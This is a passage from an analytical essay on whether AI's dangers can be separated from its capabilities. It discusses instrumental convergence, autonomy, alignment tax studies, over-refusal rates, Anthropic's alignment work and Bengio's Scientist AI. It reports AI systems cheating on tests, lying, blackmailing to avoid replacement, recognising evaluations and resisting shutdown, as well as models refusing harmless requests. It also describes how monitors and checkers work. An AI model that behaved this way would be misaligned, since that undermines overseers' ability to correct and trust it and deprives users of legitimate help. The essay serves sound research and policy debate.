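In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result without assuming a single distribution. They took any assignment of rewards to outcomes and considered every way of shuffling those rewards among the outcomes. Most of the shuffled versions make staying on optimal in environments with a certain symmetry, where an agent that stays on can reach everything equivalent to shutdown and other outcomes as well. The researchers counted every shuffle equally and assumed an agent that chooses perfectly.

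In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also tests the thesis on agents with randomly selected desires. He finds that rational agents lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep more choices open. He does not find the same for the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and he thinks the result gives at best weak support to Bostrom's forecast of catastrophe.

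Developers reward some behaviour and discourage the rest rather than picking goals at random, so the outcome in the example above depends on how large they can make *w*. MIRI replies that training produces unpredictable stand-ins for what developers wanted, much as evolution gave humans a taste for sugar and fat rather than a wish to spread their genes. If MIRI is right, a random draw may be a tolerable approximation. Otherwise the theorems are still true but have little bearing on the systems that companies build. For example, training that rewards a model for finishing a job within days need not give it goals that span years.

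### Autonomy is the product

A system that only answered questions would have few opportunities to resist anybody. The third argument is that buyers will want more than that.

1. AI saves the most labour when it works without people watching over it.
2. The less people watch over it, the more harm it can do before anyone intervenes.
3. Therefore restrictions that reduce the harm also reduce the saving.

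In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that longer tasks require more initiative, and that companies advertise this initiative. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. MIRI notes that a company could bury a superintelligence deep underground with no connection to anything, where it would be safe but useless.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a version of this problem. Models that can work for long periods can solve hard, open-ended problems, but their persistence also gives them more chances to take unwanted actions. During limited use inside the company, one such model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. It restored limited access after writing new tests, improving the model's training, starting to monitor whole runs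 of work and giving users more control. OpenAI took this as support for releasing systems gradually and correcting them. Someone who thinks the danger is inseparable from the capability could reply that the company recovered only part of the model's use and had to supervise that part more closely.

Competition adds pressure to accept the risk. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will struggle to restrain it, which he calls a trap. But he also writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he believes deeply in humanity's ability to prevail.

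One objection is that autonomy comes from a separate part of the system. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that language models only predict text, and that goals and plans are handled by conventional software that engineers build on top and can understand. That describes some early agents well. It is less true of the model in OpenAI's account, which the company had trained specifically for long-running tasks, so at least some of the persistence was in the model itself.

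A better objection is that an agent can be given autonomy over some steps and not others. Suppose an agent does eight hours of a programmer's work in 24 steps, and a person needs five minutes to approve each step. Approving every step takes two hours, which reduces the time saved from eight hours to six. If only three steps could do serious damage, approving just those takes 15 minutes, about 3% of the eight hours. The loss is small as long as someone can tell in advance which steps are dangerous and can understand what they are approving. Both become harder as the work gets further beyond the checker's abilities.

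### Human experts are dangerous too

The argument that skill can serve any end seems to prove too much, since it would also make the dangers of ordinary human expertise unmanageable. Surgeons know how to kill, locksmiths know how to burgle, and chemists know how to make poisons, yet societies train all of them and manage the danger with licences, laws and wages.

People who hold this view reply that human experts are slow, few and similar to one another. A chemist takes years to train, can work in only one place at a time and fears prison. Bostrom argues that human minds form a tight cluster among possible minds, so we can guess what most experts will refuse to do, while an artificial agent might share none of their motives. At a minimum, MIRI pictures a superintelligence as a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times human speed.

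The reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument by attributing the danger to speed, the number of copies and unfamiliar motives as well as to skill. Developers have some control over the first two, since they could run fewer copies or run them more slowly. That would make the product less valuable, so part of the danger would still be inseparable from the benefit, but the loss of value would be gradual.

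### Could any evidence count against it?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that AI needs its own rules. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a tool people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that we should not treat it as a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, although both transformed the economy.

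Critics complain that the other side has an answer to any such comparison. If earlier technologies proved manageable, the reply is that AI is different. If today's models behave well, the reply is that they are too weak to be dangerous, or that they can detect that someone is watching. If a practical bottleneck seems likely to slow a superintelligence, the reply is that a clever enough system will find a way round it. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called their critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", and 80,000 Hours lists it among the critiques in *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*. A review in Lawfare complains more mildly that the book's thesis depends on questions Yudkowsky and Soares perhaps cannot settle, including how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

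MIRI gives critics some grounds for the charge. It warns readers against relying on analogies, yet compares AI to tigers, evolution and the replacement of horses by cars. It also argues that people can test only once a theory of how a superintelligence would behave, when the system actually has the chance to take over.

Everyone has to reason about unprecedented systems from first principles. We can learn little from the history of electricity about whether a machine can do all intellectual work, because power stations don't do intellectual work. Treating AI as a normal technology also requires judging which past technologies it resembles.

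People can fairly demand that evidence count both for and against the view. Suppose someone gives the view a 50% chance of being true. They expect a test to catch a model evading its restrictions with probability 80% if the view is true and 40% if it is false. Catching the model should raise their confidence to 67%, and finding nothing should lower it to 25%. If they object that a dangerous model would hide its behaviour during the test, they should have started with a figure below 80%, and catching a model would then support the view less.

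### What the view predicts

MIRI makes at least one prediction that researchers can test on today's systems, which is that AI will appear more goal-directed as it gets better at long tasks. It cites OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that planned more than earlier models and was also more tenacious. If this is right, more capable models should try harder to get around restrictions, and training them to stop should make them worse at long tasks. People who think misalignment is a defect expect that developers can reduce it without making models much less useful.

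The generality argument implies that AI systems that learn better will need less help to recover a skill their developers removed. If buyers value autonomy most, we should also expect customers to switch from narrower or more closely supervised systems to autonomous ones as those improve, even if they are more expensive. Anthony Aguirre, who wants companies to build AI tools instead of general systems, concedes in Keep The Future Human that cures for diseases would then take longer, which he calls "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worth accepting, but if the autonomy argument is right, most buyers will disagree.

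Those who would rather control how people use AI expect to block dangerous requests without disrupting most legitimate work. If the danger is the capability itself, that should become harder as models improve, because more of the valuable work will require skills that could also do serious harm. The strongest evidence against the view that capability is the danger would be a model that did months of work as well as any rival and still let people stop or retrain it, even when it had no sign of being tested.

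## The view that the danger is a defect that can be engineered out

Some alignment researchers expect developers to be able to build a model that has AI's benefits without its dangers. They see misalignment as a defect that can be removed, like the sulphur in coal. The orthogonality thesis, usually cited as a warning, can also support their view.

### Two readings of the orthogonality thesis

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence could, for example, devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent.

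The thesis can be read as a warning that a machine will not necessarily become good as it becomes more intelligent. But if a highly capable system can have almost any goal, it can also have a good one, such as helping people and letting them correct it. Letting people correct it has to be part of the goal, because instrumental convergence would otherwise give even a well-meaning agent a reason to resist shutdown. On this second reading, capability does not inherently bring misalignment, so the two are separable at the level of the mechanism.

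On either reading, we still don't know how hard the work is. Bostrom notes that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence goals that respect humans may be difficult in practice. A flawless program of a million lines is also logically possible, but it is hard to write. The work also has to leave the benefits intact. *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, an essay on the EA Forum, counts the problem as solved only if people can get a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligent AI.

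### From possible to affordable

Developers need ways to specify the goals they want, instil them in a system, and verify that the system has them.

Specifying goals looked very hard before language models. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing millions of games against itself, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* recounts that it wasn't clear how anyone could teach such a system human values. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of opinions about what is kind or unfair. Anthropic can therefore write a "constitution" for its Claude models in ordinary language and expect them to know what "harmless" means. But a model that knows what people value doesn't necessarily care about it.

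The best evidence that developers can instil goals with little effort comes from Anthropic, where Jan Leike leads the Alignment Science team. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he says that he grew nervous early in 2025 about models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Some cheated on programming tests or lied, and most would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being replaced. His team responded with some example data, some training scenarios and some synthetic data for the system that assigns rewards. By his account, this kind of misbehaviour fell to essentially zero in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, and stayed there in later models up to the time he wrote.

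In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) intervened earlier, while their models were first learning to predict text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For one model, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well when the stakes were high. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned and served aims such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. On scenarios that the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. But these were small models choosing between two written answers, so the result may not hold for an agent that works alone for a week.

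Verification is harder. Anthropic has one AI model put another into situations that might tempt it to misbehave, such as an imminent shutdown, while a third judges the second model's behaviour. Leike calls this the best available measure but a very imperfect one. For instance, a model may behave better when it recognises a test. His team found and removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 better at recognising tests, and the finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. He concludes that test awareness explains little of the improvement. Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that this can catch far more misbehaviour than watching actions alone, though the method may be fragile.

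All these checks depend on people understanding what they are reading. Leike says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet superhuman, and he considers aligning superhuman models an unsolved problem. He wants to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to take it over. A reader commented on his essay that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

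Experts have revised their views in both directions. In January 2026, according to Transformer, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. In December 2025, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that safe, aligned AI was possible, but that companies would not build it without regulation. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that by October 2026 he was saying alignment might be impossible. Tests had just shown that the model OpenAI planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive and misaligned in other ways, and the company had to scrap it.

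### The alignment tax

Even if developers can make aligned systems, companies may not want them if the alignment tax is high. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways to deal with this. People can accept the tax, for instance by coordinating so that no company loses out to a less careful rival, or do research that lowers it. On the Alignment Forum, markovial and Dakara write that if there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, while at the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. If misalignment were completely inseparable from a system's abilities, the tax would be at its maximum.

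*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a difference in test scores:

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

Here Φ is the score on general tests, θ_pre is the model before safety training and θ_safe is the model afterwards. The tax is negative if safety training improves the score. The formula leaves out drawbacks that don't affect the score, such as the need for extra computing power.

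The tax has been negative before, at least by the measure customers care about. In 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human ratings to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 often continued a text when people wanted it to follow an instruction, so the training fixed something customers already disliked, though it also lowered scores on some standard tests. Teaching a model to refuse requests is different, because some customers wanted what it now refuses.

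Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* a large positive tax in a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering. They safety-trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples. One set of examples contained long reasoning about each harmful question, and the other contained almost immediate refusals.

| Model | Average accuracy in maths and science | Harmful questions that got a harmful answer |
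|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After safety training with quick refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

These results resemble a rising abatement cost curve. The first 30 points of harm reduction came with a 7-point loss of accuracy, and the next 30 came with a further 24-point loss, which left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. But two training sets are weak evidence for a curve, and results varied between models. Training on the long-reasoning examples cut one other model's harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1% and lowered its accuracy on graduate-level science questions by one point. The same training lowered a third model's accuracy on those questions by 8 points and didn't make it any safer. The measure of harm is also broad, since one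 question that Huang and colleagues present as harmful asks for a Spanish swear word.

Part of the safety tax seems to come from the training method. Developers often train a model to imitate whole answers that it did not write. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that this adjusts the model on every word, including words unrelated to safety, and so disturbs its general reasoning. The paper's method trains the model on its own answers and concentrates the corrections on the parts that matter for safety, which improves the trade-off between safety and reasoning.

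How much capability is lost to alignment also depends on the model. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes a method for adjusting how strongly a model is aligned. At the stronger setting, a model built on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 82.2% to 65.5% on school maths problems, while one built on Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 57.0% to 54.7%. Both scored 5 to 7 points higher on a test of truthfulness. In the pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues, the average loss across seven standard tests was at most 4 points. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that improving one must reduce the other, and these varied results support that advice.

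None of these studies measured the performance an agent might lose on long tasks when training makes it more willing to accept interruption. That loss matters most to people who think the danger is the capability itself.

Safeguards also use computing power. Anthropic uses safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect risky requests or outputs and block or reroute them. They guard against misuse rather than misalignment, but they show how quickly the computing power a safeguard needs can fall. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version added 23.7% to the computing power required, and the next added about 1%. The newer system examines calculations the model has already done, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computing power.

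Customers are worse off when a model refuses a harmless request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports how often the company's models refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Opus 5 refused 0.09% of them when tested as software developers access it, without extra instructions, and 0.47% on the consumer website. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% and 1.54%, respectively. The tests left out the classifiers, which can block further requests.

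Averages this low can hide much larger losses for specialists. In *BioFirewall* (2026), models screened biological sequences for hazards. Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences and 82.8% of the toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused almost as many toxins, 76.4%, but only 6.6% of the harmless sequences. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused no sequences of either kind. Anthropic's first classifiers were similarly uneven in chemistry, wrongly flagging 1.5% of the questions in a general exam and 26% of those in a graduate-level one, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the mistakes will become rarer as classifiers improve.

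### Do goals and intelligence come apart?

Some moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, could reject the orthogonality thesis outright.

1. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover the moral facts.
2. Anyone who fully understands a moral fact is motivated to act on it.
3. Therefore a sufficiently intelligent agent would act morally.

If this is right, a sufficiently intelligent machine would need no alignment. Bostrom replies that the machine might have another desire strong enough to override the moral one. It might also be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty a full grasp of morality requires. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants.

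Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction and planning. A realist could complain that this definition guarantees his conclusion, but it is the right one for judging danger, because an agent with those skills can do great harm whether or not philosophers consider it rational. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both as mathematical ideals and as physical systems.

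A more practical objection is that the thesis is true but misleading. Developers don't choose a model's intelligence and its goals separately, because the same training shapes both. Huang and colleagues compared three reasoning models built from the same base model. All three gave more harmful answers than the base model, and those that had improved most in science gave the most, though nobody had set out to make them harmful. The link between intelligence and goals can also help. Dario Amodei, quoted in Transformer, thinks that models inherit many humanlike motivations from the text they learn from, and *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models have also been more aligned, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. A thesis about which minds are possible doesn't show which ones training is likely to produce, so it gives little support to either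 pessimists who think good goals must be rare or optimists who think developers can simply choose them.

Those who see misalignment as a defect can reply that sulphur also comes out of the ground mixed with carbon, yet engineers separate the two. Their argument depends on whether further training can change a model's goals without much damage to its abilities. The pretraining experiment suggests that it can in small models. Leike makes a similar claim about large ones, though his example changes the goals for the worse. He thinks it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart. Still, the evidence about what happens inside models is limited. Researchers have located components involved in refusal in particular models, but *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that this does not mean that safety as a whole is an added filter.

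### Why alignment does not prevent misuse

A perfectly obedient system would help a malicious user as readily as anyone else. Developers already make systems close to this for testing. Anthropic trains "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, and used one as an automated attacker when it tested Opus 5. If Leike is right that goals are easy to change, someone who stole a well-aligned model could also retrain it to serve them.

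A system with good goals would refuse to help with harm, but it would still have to judge what the user intended. A well-meaning pharmacist can fill a forged prescription without knowing it is forged. Suppose 100 people ask a model the same question about a toxin, in the same words, and one of them is a poisoner. The model can help all of them or none of them, and even with better values it could not identify which one to refuse.

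Anthropic found that Opus 5's failures in several areas were concentrated in harmful requests that users presented as fiction, role-play or a mock-up. Making a model more suspicious can lead it to refuse more legitimate requests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, on tests of programming requests related to cyberattacks, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

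Work on misuse may not help with misalignment either. Tice and colleagues gave their best-behaved model further training in which the safety examples mostly concerned misuse. Afterwards, it chose misaligned actions slightly more often, which they attribute to the mismatch between the two kinds of safety data.

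## The view that useful AI can be built without the dangerous part

Researchers who hold this view tend to accept that a general AI system pursuing its own goals is hard to make safe, but they think people could get the medicines, forecasts and software they want from a different kind of system. Wind farms cut emissions in a similar way, by supplying the same electricity as a coal plant without anyone having to clean up the plant.

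### Services and tools

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, set out the broadest version of this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pointed out that people want AI to do particular tasks, each with a limited scope, budget and deadline. Developers could meet those wants with a large collection of services, which he called comprehensive AI services, instead of one agent that does everything. A company looking for a new drug might use one service to search the literature, another to suggest molecules and a third to predict which are poisonous, with its chemists deciding what to pursue at each stage. One service would develop new ones, so in principle the collection could come to do anything a superintelligent agent could. No service would need a goal that outlasted its task, so none would have much reason to avoid shutdown.

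Biology already has services of this kind. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold uses a protein's amino acid sequence to predict the shape the protein folds into. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives protein folding as the best-known example of narrow AI advancing science. AlphaFold's lack of autonomy doesn't make it less useful to biologists, because they only want the predicted shape.

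In his essay *Keep The Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties. A self-driving car acts autonomously but does only one job, while a chatbot that only answers questions is general but leaves people to act on its answers. Aguirre would allow both, but would use caps on computing power and strict liability for developers to stop companies from combining high levels of all three properties in one system.

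All three properties come in degrees, though. Suppose a chatbot gains a web browser, then the ability to run code, then permission to work unattended for an hour. It is now much closer to the forbidden combination, but it isn't obvious which step a regulator should have objected to.

### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of modern deep learning, thinks an AI system can be general and highly intelligent without having goals. According to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, he rejects the idea that we must either build agents or give up AI's rewards. He and his colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be brilliant but has almost no affordances. The group's design, Scientist AI, would keep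 the intelligence, remove the goals and limit the affordances to stating probabilities. Removing either the goals or the affordances should be enough to prevent dangerous agency, but the design restricts both in case one restriction fails.

Ordinary language models learn to continue human writing, so they learn to imitate people, including people who lie or fear death. The Scientist AI design starts by relabelling the training text. If an old advertisement claims that smoking is harmless, the system would receive the statement "an advertiser claimed that smoking is harmless" and would have to explain why the advertiser wrote it. The claim might be true, or the advertiser might have wanted to sell cigarettes. Only things like direct measurements, proofs and program outputs would enter as facts. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call this relabelling contextualisation in *Safety from Honesty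 in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

In the 2025 design, a world model then proposes theories that could explain the data. It weights each one by how simple it is and how well it fits:

*P*(theory | data) ∝ 2^(−*L*) × *P*(data | theory)

Here *L* is the number of bits needed to write the theory down. Ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable before anyone looks at the data. Bengio and his co-authors expect this to count against theories that contain a hidden agenda, since an agenda takes extra bits to describe.

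Another component, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories. Suppose two theories fit the evidence equally well, and one puts the chance that a drug damages the liver at 90% while the other puts it at 2%. A system that settled on one theory would be confident and might be badly wrong. Scientist AI should answer 46%, which would give a doctor reason to run more tests. Nobody can average over every possible theory, so a neural network approximates the result, and more computing power should bring it closer to the single correct answer.

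Scientist AI is supposed to lack goals because of how it learns. Developers often reward a chatbot for answers that people like, which can teach it to flatter. Scientist AI would instead learn from a fixed set of data, and the effects of its answers would not feed back into that round of training. It would keep no memory between questions. People could also ask it to assume that nobody will see its answer, so that it couldn't favour a self-fulfilling election forecast.

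### Using it as a check on agents

Bengio expects companies to build agents anyway, so he also wants Scientist AI to check the agents' actions. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that it breaks a safety rule under at least one plausible reading of that rule, and block the action if the chance is too high.

The 2026 paper gives an exact rule for releasing the system's own answers. Let *p*₁ be the predicted chance of some specified harm if the system releases an answer, and *p*₀ the chance if it stays silent. The system stays silent whenever

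ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)) ≥ α

where people choose the threshold α. If an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the left-hand side is about 0.7, and a threshold of 0.5 would block it. But fifty answers that each added 0.1 would all get through, and if their effects simply added up, they would raise a 1% chance of harm to 60%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that answers which are acceptable one at a time could add up to something worse. Anyone deploying the system would have to show how the separate risks combine before they could set a budget for the total.

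A check of this kind leaves the risky system running, much as a scrubber cleans a power plant's exhaust rather than replacing the plant with a wind farm. It may also require a lot of computing. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that the checker must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. If checking an action took as much computing as choosing it, the check would double the computing needed, whereas Anthropic's newer classifiers add about 1%.

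### What LawZero has built and measured

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Its main publication since then is the 2026 paper, which is a mathematical argument rather than a working system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises the conclusion as an extremely small chance, under stated conditions, that training produces a dangerous predictor. The theorem itself is short:

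*P*(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

The predictors that training could start from are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

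The case therefore depends almost entirely on whether *R* and *C* are small. The paper argues that *R* is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Its example is a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical moments in each user's conversations. The checker would have to misjudge all 10,000 moments. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10^(−20,000).

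The paper calls this figure illustrative. The theorem rightly does not assume that errors are independent, since a single blind spot, such as a failure to recognise one style of manipulation, could cause all 10,000 together. The argument for *C* is that training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world, so it does not directly push the predictor toward dangerous ones. Nobody can directly compute either number in practice. Experiments could show that *R* is large but could not certify that it is small.

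The proof also doesn't cover misuse, mistakes caused by too little data, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. The rest of the design relies on contextualisation, which exists only as a list of requirements without a finished algorithm.

In late November 2026, LawZero's research page had descriptions of Scientist AI and one experimental paper, which tested other developers' models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal calculations while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could tell, often with perfect accuracy. One kind of disturbance resembles a technique that developers use only in training, so a model might be able to notice that it is being trained. This is a reason to worry about existing models, but it provides little evidence about whether Scientist AI would work. LawZero still described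 Scientist AI's use as a check on agents as something it expects.

Scientist AI's training would penalise probabilities that contradict each other. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a news source is careful, and a 90% chance that the source's report is true if the source is careful, or 40% if it is careless. It should then give the report a 70% chance of being true, since 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. In an outside test of this property, *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) put questions like this to seven ordinary models, asking for each probability separately so that a model could not see its other answers.

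Two models were already nearly consistent. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from what its other answers implied by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worst, with an average gap equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%. Haiku, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed substantial inconsistency that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, so asking again would not remove it. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, so a checker could use the gap to flag unreliable answers without knowing the correct ones.

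These results make Scientist AI's target look more attainable, but the special training look less necessary for reaching it. We can't infer a system's goals from them, since a system with a hidden agenda could have perfectly consistent beliefs.

### How much value would remain

In principle, Drexler's services keep all of AI's value, but connecting them takes more work. Aguirre's rule keeps specialised tools and closely supervised general ones, but gives up the virtual employees that TIME says companies such as OpenAI and Google aim to create, which could do practically any job.

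Scientist AI falls somewhere between the two. In the research use that Bengio and colleagues describe, it would compare several theories about, say, a disease, and propose the experiments most likely to distinguish between them. People would approve and run the experiments, and the results would go into the next round of training. It would therefore do much of the thinking in science but little of the labour. A company that wants a month of programming done would get less from it, because it could estimate whether a change to the code would work, but something else would have to write and install the change.

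It isn't clear how much autonomy adds to research at present. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original researchers scored the work 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. On this evidence, a laboratory that gave up agents would lose engineering labour more than ideas. But the experiment covered only two projects and had no comparison group of researchers using the same models as tools, which would have come much closer to measuring what autonomy adds.

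AI companies clearly expect buyers to want autonomy. When LawZero launched in 2025, TIME reported that companies such as OpenAI and Google were investing heavily in agents. But that spending is based on expected demand. It doesn't measure how much more buyers would pay for an agent than for a good tool, which is needed to estimate the value lost by giving up agents.

### Would agents win anyway?

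The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AIs will lose to agent AIs, partly for economic reasons. A person has to read a tool's advice and act on it, so a firm that relies on tools will be slower than a rival whose system acts by itself, and will pay more in wages.

He also argued that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose actions can choose which data to learn from, which calculations to run and when to look something up. An agent should therefore become better than a tool even at answering questions, which is what the tool is built to do.

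AI companies have since moved in the direction he expected. TIME reports that they reward models for taking a series of actions that solves a problem, and that the best score on a test of real software problems rose from 2% to 71.7% during 2024. Many other things about the models changed that year, so the rise doesn't show how much of it came from agency.

Bengio and his co-authors reply to the argument about intelligence in their 2026 paper. They suggest that ordinary software around the predictor could search databases, run simulations and hand over the results, under rules that people can inspect. A learned component could even choose which searches to make, as long as its training defined success as better predictions rather than effects on the world. They accept that a good predictor needs to gather evidence actively, but try to get that benefit without training it on the usual rewards.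 Whether such a system could keep up with one that learns directly from acting is an empirical question, and they leave the design of a version that can use tools fully to later work.

The economic argument is harder to answer with a better design. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio acknowledges most leading laboratories are still betting on agents, under pressure from the prospect of quick profits and lower costs. His 2025 paper gives a political answer, which is that governments may find it easier to agree on limits for dangerous AI if people can get many of AI's benefits safely. Clean AI could then be worth having even if it would lose in an open market.

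### A predictor in a loop

Someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly asks it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer and reports what happened. Bengio and his co-authors raise this problem themselves. The dangers of instrumental convergence could then return, since a truthful answer might be that a determined agent would copy itself or disable its off switch.

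Energy has no close parallel. Nobody can convert a solar panel into a coal plant by writing a few lines of code.

The proposed defence is a second copy of Scientist AI that refuses dangerous questions. This should work while the developer runs the system on its own computers and controls every request. It would fail against anyone who stole the model and ran it without the second copy, so Bengio and his colleagues also call for security measures and laws. They fear that present training methods produce goals nobody asked for. Their design could still reduce that danger, because a person would have to build the agent deliberately.

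### Narrow tools can be hazardous

Removing agency does even less to address dangerous knowledge. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with their company's drug-design program. The program normally penalised molecules that it predicted would be toxic. The researchers changed it to reward toxicity, and in less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. It had no goals beyond its scoring rule and could not hold a conversation. In a drug-discovery business built from Drexler's services, the service that predicts which molecules are poisonous would be among the most useful, and it could also be used to design poisons.

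Defenders of narrow AI can reply that each tool is dangerous only in its own field. The molecules existed only on a computer, and making them would have taken a skilled chemist with the right ingredients. A developer can also restrict a specialised tool to professionals, or leave hazardous data out of its training, with much less disruption than for a general model. These replies do not work for Scientist AI, because it is meant to be general. The 2025 paper lists the design of biological weapons and political propaganda among the system's possible misuses.

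### The conditions that helped clean energy

Clean energy spread because its cost fell, governments subsidised it while it was expensive, and customers got the same product. AlphaFold meets the cost condition, since anyone can download its predictions for free. Scientist AI has no price yet because there is no finished system to sell. Bengio and his co-authors expect it to need much less real-world data than current models do, by analogy with Go. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, and a program can use them to generate unlimited practice games. But nobody can give a machine the rules of the world, and Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge in the 2025 paper that this approach has generally been less successful where a system has to learn the rules for itself. Averaging over many explanations also takes more computing than giving one answer.

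LawZero receives some subsidy, on a small scale. TRT World put its launch funding at $30 million, in an industry worth roughly $1 trillion. The 2026 paper acknowledges support from charities and public research funders in Canada and Britain, and LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. According to TRT World, Bengio told the Guardian that the aim is to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a full-sized version. Solar power had similar research funding, but governments also guaranteed a good price for the electricity, which gave manufacturers a market years before they could compete. A comparable policy for AI might commit hospitals or ministries to buying non-agentic systems.

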